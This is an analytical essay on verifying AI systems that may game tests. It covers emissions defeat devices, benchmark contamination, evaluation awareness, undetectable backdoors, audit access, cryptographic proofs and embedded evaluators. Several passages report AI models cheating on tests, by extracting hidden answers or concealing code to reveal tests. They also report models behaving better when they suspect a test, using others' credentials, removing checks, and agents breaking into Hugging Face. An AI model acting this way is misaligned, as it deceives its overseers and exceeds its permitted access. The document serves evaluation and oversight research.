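The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, discovered the gap while trying to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving, as ICCT explains. It was not looking for fraud when it hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.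 WVU Today (2015) reports that on the road one Volkswagen exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the agencies investigated and demanded an explanation, and that Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained "defeat devices".

The required result was clear and measurable, but the check was too predictable. A manufacturer that knows the exact test can write software to pass it. US law also regulated design by banning defeat devices, but the standard test could not detect them. The EPA already had the power to test cars in conditions expected in normal use. A week after accusing Volkswagen, it told all manufacturers to expect such tests in addition to the standard ones (EPA, 2015).

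Suppliers can also tailor a product to a test without using hidden software. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes how some manufacturers exploited leeway in the old European laboratory test, for example over tyre pressure and brake adjustment. Between 2001 and 2016, average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars fell by almost 31 per cent in official tests but by only 9 per cent on the road. Road emissions were about 7 per cent above the official figure in 2001 and 40 per cent above it in 2016.

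Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is good evidence that this worked. The centre tested 117 cars on the road. Most diesels approved before the change emitted far more than their laboratory limits of 180 or 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, in some cases several grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met their road limits, which were at first 2.1 times the laboratory limits and later 1.43 times, partly to allow for less precise instruments.

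The centre drove the cars only in conditions that the road test permits, so its results provide little evidence about emissions in other conditions. The European Court of Auditors notes that the test excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, and warns that manufacturers may now optimise their cars for the road test instead. A test that covers more conditions leaves less room for such optimisation, but manufacturers still have an incentive to do it.

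### Leaked questions and repeated attempts

According to the European Court of Auditors, European vehicle manufacturers could test a new model many times before inviting the official testers to carry out the final test. A developer of a learned system can go further and train it on the test questions, in which case it may learn the answers without learning the task.

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of language models' programming ability, shows how behaviour under test can differ from behaviour in use without anyone intending it. It has 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The programmers' original fixes are also public, and many developers train their models on public code, so a model may have seen the fixes during training.

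OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from different developers, about each problem over 15 rounds. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

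The audit also examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, mostly because the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a model that had seen no answers could score at most about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

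The two defects make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the problem doesn't state, a model that has seen the original fix can supply the name, while a model that programs better but hasn't seen the fix fails. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill.

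OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. It has also called for privately written tests, which cost more but are less likely to end up in training data.

A verifier can keep its certification set secret and still lose its protection if suppliers may try repeatedly. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the supplier submits 20 such models and the verifier tests each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is

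1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 per cent. The supplier can then sell the one that passed, with a valid certificate at "95 per cent confidence".

The verifier can correct for this if it knows the number of attempts in advance. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at about 5 per cent over 20 attempts, it must reduce the chance per attempt to 0.25 per cent. In a zero-failure test of the runway detector, each attempt would then need about 60,000 approaches instead of about 30,000. This increase is moderate, but the verifier must also count attempts made elsewhere, since a supplier could go to several certification bodies and report only the success.

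Reusing the same test data is worse than the formula suggests, because the supplier learns something about the data from each result. Even a supplier who sees only the overall score can keep the changes that raise it and drop the rest. After enough rounds, the model may fit the test set better than it fits the task. The verifier can limit this by disclosing little and replacing the test set before using it to score many submissions.

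### High scores by forbidden means

Fresh questions do not help if the system can get a high score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how well OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks (METR, 2026). METR reports a 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time.

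GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions.

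The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

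Deciding how to score cheating is easier for a buyer who wants a safe product than it was for METR, which was trying to measure ability. If the requirement forbids breaking into the scoring program, then doing so is a failure, even if the final answer is right. The requirement has to state this before testing begins, or the supplier and verifier will argue about it afterwards. METR adds that the wording of the task can influence how often a model cheats, so the verifier should also set the wording in advance.

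Counting cheating as failure works only when the verifier detects it. METR could read the model's working notes, which a verifier with black-box access may not see. A grader that relies on the model's own account of its work is easy to fool. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a blog post about an Anthropic model, the author at first thought the automated graders had wrongly accused the model of cheating, but on closer reading found that the numbers the model claimed to have used in its solutions differed from those in its code.

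Exploits do not always change a result much. When Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it found three more questions that the model had answered by unintended means. Marking those answers wrong lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. The verifier can show how much exploits matter by publishing the result under each way of counting them, as METR did.

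### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to recognise emissions tests, whereas language models can learn to recognise tests from their training data without anyone programming them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Common clues include invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour.

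The concern predates the current models. In 2025, Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and OpenAI reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. They warned that the model's growing awareness of being tested might have caused part of the improvement.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Neo Research, the laboratory behind this finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

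Whether a model detects a test matters to a verifier only if detection changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. The peralice post describes a simple experiment on a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the experiment tested only one obvious cue in one environment. But it suggests that a test could make a newer model look far more honest than it is in use.

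OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. Their study, published in November 2026 and described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), examined whether six models respect warnings they meet while working. All six did worse in a safety test than in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models stated in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, but in only 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

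The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61 per cent of runs. When it guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded in only 23 per cent, perhaps because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

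A simple model shows why the direction matters. Let a be the share of cases in which the system recognises a test, rightly or wrongly. Its overall failure rate is

a × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it does not)

Suppose a system suspects it is being tested in 70 per cent of test cases and 10 per cent of cases in use. If it fails in 2 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent otherwise, the verifier will measure a failure rate of 4.4 per cent, while users will experience 9.2 per cent. If the two failure rates are swapped, the verifier will measure 7.6 per cent and users will experience 2.8 per cent. No fixed safety margin can correct both errors, because the first measurement is too low and the second is too high.

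The verifier could in principle correct the result by estimating each term, but a model can recognise a test without any sign of this in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model studied distinguished evaluation from deployment somewhere in its internal layers. A model's statements about being tested may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that voicing awareness had little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models.

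Developers can intervene more directly because they have access to the model's internals. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its behavioural tests. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as reporting a modest increase in some bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. This may mean that the model is somewhat less safe in use than under test. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users.

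*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The evaluator concluded that its tests could not settle the question because the model too often said it was being tested.

Verifiers can measure how recognisable a test is before they rely on it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives models records of tests and of real use, and measures how well the models can tell them apart. A test that models can readily identify may still be useful for finding faults, but its failure rate is weak evidence of how often models will fail in use. Verifiers must also repeat the measurement for new models, since OpenAI says that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

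### Triggers that outside testing cannot find

All the failures described so far leave some observable difference between test and use. A malicious supplier could instead plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. The system would behave well both under test and in ordinary service until someone used the trigger.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no verifier with black-box access can detect using a realistic amount of computing, however the verifier chooses its inputs. The proof rests on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. A fast way to solve those problems would break the guarantee, along with much of the internet's security.

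They also proved a version in which the verifier sees the weights and the training data and still cannot find the backdoor. This result covers only particular training methods. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

The paper states its conclusion broadly, as the impossibility of detecting backdoors in classifiers, but its theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. The theorem gives no reason to think that any product on sale contains one. It also does not apply to accidental faults, which nobody has designed to stay hidden. A buyer who trusts the supplier can reasonably worry more about these faults, such as errors caused by fog or worn runway markings.

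The theorem shows that more testing will not be enough for a buyer who does not trust the supplier. A trigger as hard to guess as a random password of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, so 30,000 test approaches, or even 30 billion, would be unlikely to include it. The statistical claim about ordinary approaches could still be true, because the trigger would almost never occur by chance, but it would not cover an attacker who chooses when to use the trigger.

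Checks on each output still work, because they do not depend on the system behaving as it did before. A monitor that can brake a car will still brake it when a trigger caused the network's mistake, provided the malicious supplier did not also build the monitor.

### Which remedy addresses which failure

Verifiers have four main remedies that do not require them to understand the model:

| Remedy | Failures it addresses | Main weakness |
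|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests | Special preparation by the supplier | The system may still recognise the test |
| Sampling from live use | Design for the test, leaked questions, evaluation awareness | Harm may come first, and rare failures need very large samples |
| Fresh certification sets | Leaked questions, learning from earlier attempts | Little effect on scoring exploits or evaluation awareness |
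| Penalties | Deliberate cheating by the supplier | Someone has to discover and prove it |

A system may detect a test even when its supplier has no warning of it. If an inspector had taken a Volkswagen from a dealer unannounced and run the standard laboratory cycle, the software would still have detected the cycle. The road tests worked because the driving differed from that cycle. Testers can do the same with an online model by sending test questions through ordinary accounts, mixed with ordinary requests, so that neither the supplier nor the model can pick them out.

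Sampling from live use goes further, because the cases are real. A few samples can reveal a fault shared by many products, as in the cars with the same software. But European rules require market surveillance authorities to test only one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, and to check emissions on only a fifth of the vehicles they test. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands might have to check the emissions of only three cars a year, which would leave most models untested.

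A verifier can check whether a system behaves the same in use as under test by sampling live use and comparing failure rates. If a system fails in 1 per cent of test cases and 2 per cent of real ones, the verifier needs about 2,300 cases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, it needs about 235,000 of each. Someone must also judge every real case correctly, and the supplier, who usually holds the records, must provide a fair sample. Comparisons like OpenAI's are therefore practical for common failures, but not for the rare ones that matter most in aviation.

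Some verifiers also search deliberately for bad behaviour. OpenAI gives automated auditors a large amount of computing power for this, and the auditors have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that stood in their way. These searches can reveal a problem that random sampling would miss, but they do not show how often it occurs in real use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes. METR might become more worried if future models show much less bad behaviour, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

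Penalties work on the supplier's incentives. Cheating does not pay if

chance of discovery × penalty > gain from cheating

A high maximum penalty deters little unless testing makes discovery likely. If a manufacturer saves €1,000 per car by cheating and expects a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed €20,000 per car to deter it. At a 1 per cent chance, the penalty must exceed €100,000, but the European Commission may impose at most €30,000 per vehicle. Volkswagen set aside over $9.7 billion for its American settlements, or about $16,000 for each car involved. In Europe, by February 2019, no member state had fined a manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules, although at least three had used commercial or consumer law.

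Penalties for deliberate cheating may also be harder to apply to learned systems. In Volkswagen's case, regulators could point to software that someone had designed to detect the test. A language model may have learned in training to behave better under test, without anyone writing code for this or deciding that it should happen. A contract or law can avoid the question of intent by making the supplier pay for failures in use, whatever their cause. The supplier would then have its own reason to check whether the test results hold in use.

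## Verifying a model the verifier may not open

A verifier who can only send inputs and read outputs may miss a planted trigger, or be misled by a model that can detect tests. Suppliers are often unwilling to give more access, because a rival who obtained the weights could copy the product and a criminal could remove its safeguards. The verifier can negotiate for deeper access, ask for a cryptographic proof instead, or rely on a third party to whom the supplier grants access.

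### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into levels by what the auditor receives. The paper's names for the levels are in brackets.

| Access | What the verifier gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Answers to inputs it chooses | Test sets, attacks by trial and error |
| Partial (grey-box) | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
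| Full access to parameters (white-box) | Weights, internal signals and the ability to train the model further | Much faster attacks, study of the model's internals, searches for hidden abilities |
| Documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Training data, source code, internal test results, conversations with developers | Checks on the data and on how the supplier made its decisions |

A verifier can have the last kind of access with or without the weights. For example, when METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

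A supplier can also let auditors run any computation on the weights through an interface, without letting them copy the weights. The interface has to limit what it returns. If an auditor knows that the input to a connection is 2, and the interface returns 6 as the product of weight and input, the weight must be 3. With enough answers like that, the auditor could reconstruct the model.

### The argument over black-box audits

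Casper and colleagues' case against relying on black-box access comes down to four premises:

1. An audit should look for a system's worst behaviour as well as its usual behaviour.
2. An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and has to guess which ones matter.
3. Parameters give auditors better ways to search, and documents and staff tell them where to look.
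4. Suppliers can provide this access without much added risk of a leak.

The importance of the first premise depends on the product. A limit on a runway detector's failure rate applies to ordinary landing approaches, and few people try to fool the detector. A chatbot has many users, some of whom search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, so they will probably trigger its worst behaviour.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since the theorem on undetectable backdoors is an extreme case of it. The third is strongest for attacks on image classifiers. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph affects the network's answer. With black-box access, she can change one value at a time, which takes 3,073 queries including the original. With the weights, she can calculate all 3,072 effects in one backward pass through the network, which takes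 about as much computation as a few queries.

Access to the weights helps an auditor less with language models, because text changes in whole words and cannot be adjusted slightly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on these models are competitive. They also report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of open models, then tried them on the closed ones. This shows how useful weights are, but an auditor without them can still borrow attacks developed on other models.

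Their claims about reading a model's internals are more tentative. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations and look for flattery. If she can also read the internals, she can train a classifier to tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But a classifier may also fail because it is too simple to find information that is there.

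On the fourth premise, Casper and colleagues point to industries that already manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow legal rules on conflicts of interest. AI companies could host auditors in secure rooms on their own premises. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether, without new law, companies could hold auditors to such rules as firmly as they hold employees, but add that employees may be the greater risk because competitors regularly recruit them. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which carries out audits of this kind.

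Durand and colleagues take the opposite position for their runway detector: "We choose not to open the AI black box." They argue that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly for certifiers to study each one, and that allowing only interpretable models would give up some of the safety that better models offer. An explanation of the inner layers may help developers find faults, but in their view the certifier needs to know only how well the whole system performs.

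Durand and colleagues don't expect anyone to interpret the model's weights, but they want the applicant to keep traceable records of its design and weights, so that the certifier can confirm that the aircraft runs the version that passed. "Not opening" the model therefore means something narrower here than in a dispute over trade secrets. Durand and colleagues are also certifying only one small, monitored component, and they note that EASA regards an estimated failure probability as necessary but not sufficient.

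The two positions are therefore compatible to a large extent. Durand and colleagues want to estimate how often a component fails in known conditions, while Casper and colleagues want to find failures that nobody has listed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, in which black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit because it provides evidence about the actual system, whatever its design. Whether the auditor needs more depends on the claim:

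| Claim | Least access that can support it |
|---|---|
| The failure rate under test is below the limit | Black-box |
| No small change to this image alters the answer | Parameters, or a cryptographic proof about them |
| A little further training will not bring back a dangerous ability | The ability to train the model further |
| The test questions were not in the training data | Training data |
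| The company monitors every internal use of the model | Documents, records and staff |

Even the claim in the top row needs something extra if the verifier distrusts the supplier. When the model runs on the supplier's computers, the verifier cannot see which model produced the answers. The supplier could run the test on a larger model than the one it sells, or have a person correct the model's mistakes.

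### Proving a score without showing the model

Cryptography can rule out such substitutions during the test. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For a test score, the procedure works like this:

1. The supplier and verifier agree on the model's architecture and the scoring rule.
2. The supplier publishes a commitment, c = hash(W, r), where W is the weights and r is a secret random number. A hash function turns any file into a short string. Nobody can work back from c to the weights, and the supplier cannot find other weights that give the same c.
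3. The verifier now chooses the test data D and sends them to the supplier.
4. The supplier runs the model on D and reports the score s.
5. The supplier also produces a proof that it knows some W and r for which hash(W, r) = c and the model with weights W scores s on D.
6. The verifier runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof.

The second step must come before the third, because a supplier that saw the test first could train a model on the answers and commit to that one. For the same reason, the test set cannot be reused once the supplier has seen it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes proofs of this kind for models with private weights and public test data.

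The verifier's program can be fast because checking a calculation is often easier than doing it. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the supplier claims that A × B = C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

and a semicolon starts a new row. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, say v = (1, 2), after the supplier has stated C. She calculates B × v = (17, 23), then A × (17, 23) = (63, 143). She also calculates C × v, which is (63, 143) as well, so C passes. If the supplier had written 51 in place of 50, C × v would have been (63, 145) and she would have caught the error. With random numbers from a large range, a wrong C almost never passes.

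Ordinary multiplication of two tables with 4,000 rows and columns takes 64 billion small multiplications, while this check takes 48 million. Proof systems for neural networks use related shortcuts on committed numbers, so the verifier never sees the tables.

The supplier has to do most of the computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. At 15 minutes a run, a test of 1,000 questions would take one machine more than ten days, which a supplier might accept for a major release. But the runway detector's test has 30,000 approaches with 500 images each, so even at one second per image, the proofs would take almost six months.

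### Running the test in secure hardware

A less demanding method uses a processor with a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In a process called attestation, the processor uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a report of what it has run.

1. The supplier and verifier agree on a testing program and record its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into the sealed area and signs a report containing that hash.
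3. Both parties check the report. The supplier then sends its weights and the verifier sends its test data, both encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
4. The program runs the test and deletes the weights and data.
5. The processor signs a final report with the hashes of the program, weights and test data, together with the score.

This procedure keeps the test secret from the supplier, unlike the zero-knowledge one, so the verifier can reuse the questions. It also adds little to the running time. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 processor in its secure mode. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta.

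Hardware attestation requires both parties to trust the hardware. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. A supplier who had such a key could sign a false report, so the verifier should be reluctant to accept reports from a machine in the supplier's building. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness because it depends on mathematical assumptions rather than on who owns the computer.

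### Checking a learned result with less data

A buyer may want to know whether a model is about as good as it could be, for instance because the contract requires the best achievable accuracy. Measuring the model's error rate is easy, but it doesn't show whether a better model exists. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) showed that a supplier can sometimes prove to a distrustful buyer with much less data that no model would be much better.

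A maintenance rule illustrates the idea. An airline replaces a part when its wear score passes a threshold, and the supplier has learned from records that the best threshold is 5. This rule is wrong for 10 per cent of parts. To show that no other threshold would be much better, the supplier makes two claims:

- 5 per cent of all parts score below 5 and fail anyway.
- 5 per cent of all parts score above 5 and survive anyway.

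A threshold of 5 or higher misses all the parts in the first group, and with a threshold of 5 or lower the airline replaces all the parts in the second group unnecessarily. Every threshold is therefore wrong for at least 5 per cent of parts, so the supplier's rule makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best threshold. The airline only has to check the two percentages against its own records.

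Checking takes less data than learning when there are many thresholds. The data needed to learn all the thresholds grow in proportion to the number of kinds of part. The data needed to check the supplier's list of percentages grow roughly in proportion to the square root of that number, because the airline tests whether the list as a whole fits its records and does not estimate each entry. If the airline has 10,000 kinds of part, the square root is 100. Both amounts also depend on the accuracy required.

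Goldwasser and colleagues also found a family of rules for which checking takes nearly as much data as learning. Their results concern simple families like these, so they don't yet give the buyer of a large neural network a usable procedure. A buyer with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000, doesn't need one, because they can test directly whether the model meets that limit.

### The same model after the test

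A valid zero-knowledge proof or attested report establishes that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. If the test covers only clear days, the proof doesn't show how the model performs in fog. A model with a planted trigger can also earn a genuine score. Unless the verifier keeps a register of commitments, the supplier may have committed to 20 models and reported only the one that passed.

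The verifier also has to establish that users get the committed model. For a detector installed in an aircraft, an inspector can compare the hash of the installed weights with the one on the certificate. For an online service, the supplier could commit to each answer when giving it, and then prove that the approved model produced the answers in a random sample. If the supplier had used another model for 1 per cent of answers, a sample of 300 would reveal this with 95 per cent probability.

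Sampling is a poor way to save effort on the original test. If a supplier hid a single miss among 30,000 approaches, a check of 3,000 of them would fail to find it nine times out of ten, and that one miss could decide whether the model passes.

The commitment should also cover everything around the model that affects its answers, such as hidden instructions and filters that block certain requests. Otherwise the supplier could change the product's behaviour without changing the approved weights.

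### When European assessors may see the parameters

Annex VII of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets notified bodies access a model's parameters only as a last resort. Notified bodies are the organisations that member states authorise to assess certain high-risk systems. A notified body starts with the technical documentation. Where its task requires it, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, through a remote interface if appropriate. It can ask the supplier for more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the supplier's are unsatisfactory.

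The body can access the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and makes a reasoned request. Laws protecting intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

This order suits faults that leave some trace in tests or documents, but it works poorly for planted triggers, because a notified body whose tests all found nothing wrong would struggle to argue that they were insufficient. The rule also does not reach most of the listed high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, because the Act as adopted lets their suppliers assess them without a notified body. Annex VII does not cover general-purpose models as such, so outside access to the most capable ones has depended largely on what their developers agree to.

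### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made the same promise on 12 September.

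Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

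METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to the promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR began receiving employee-like access in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

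OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many past transcripts |
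| Staff | May share what they would tell a colleague, except customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture | Approved in advance by OpenAI, with others on request | Approved in advance by OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing about models used only internally |

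Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it may not publish results about internal models. This is a serious restriction, because Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

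Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. METR will set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a narrower scope than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

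Critics say that OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, called the promise an overstatement that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

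Judging by the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has granted less than "employee-like access". The pilots still allow checks that no outsider could do through a public interface. Apollo Research, for example, will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use, and nobody can assess that claim without the company's records. The assessors can also report what they were not allowed to see, so readers can judge how much each conclusion covers.

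Lack of time and staff may limit verifiers as much as lack of permission does. According to Mother Jones, two METR researchers and a colleague from another organisation had six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

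## The case for and against evidence about development methods

Much of what embedded evaluators read at AI companies, such as internal records and answers from staff, is process evidence about how people built and supervised a system. Aviation authorities have relied on such evidence for decades. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Testing cannot show that a system meets the strictest limits on failure.
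2. Developers who use good methods are more likely to produce systems that rarely fail.
3. A verifier should therefore count evidence of good methods towards the claim that a system rarely fails.

The first premise holds for a flight control system that is allowed only one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. It is much weaker for the runway detector, because about 30,000 approaches without a miss would support its limit of one miss in 10,000.

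The second premise is plausible, since reviewers do find mistakes, but nobody knows how large the effect is. IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, recommends stricter practices for more critical systems. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the engineers who depend on this standard still had not agreed what reliability a developer could claim for following it. They also complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

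Defenders can cite the safety record of airliners, which depend on software and rarely crash, but that record is hard to attribute to development methods. Airliners also have trained pilots, backup systems and thorough accident investigations, and practically every manufacturer follows the same software standard, so there is no comparison group. The standard also has a known weakness, because software can meet its requirements and still be dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements called for, so comparing the code with them would not have revealed the problem.

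For learned systems, there is less experience to draw on, and developers change their methods faster than anyone can collect failure data about them.

Even if both premises are true, the verifier can't tell from the conclusion how much weight to give the evidence. The weakness of testing does not make process evidence stronger, though some readers took Littlewood and Strigini's work on the limits of testing as a defence of existing certification practice.

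### What confidence in the developer is worth

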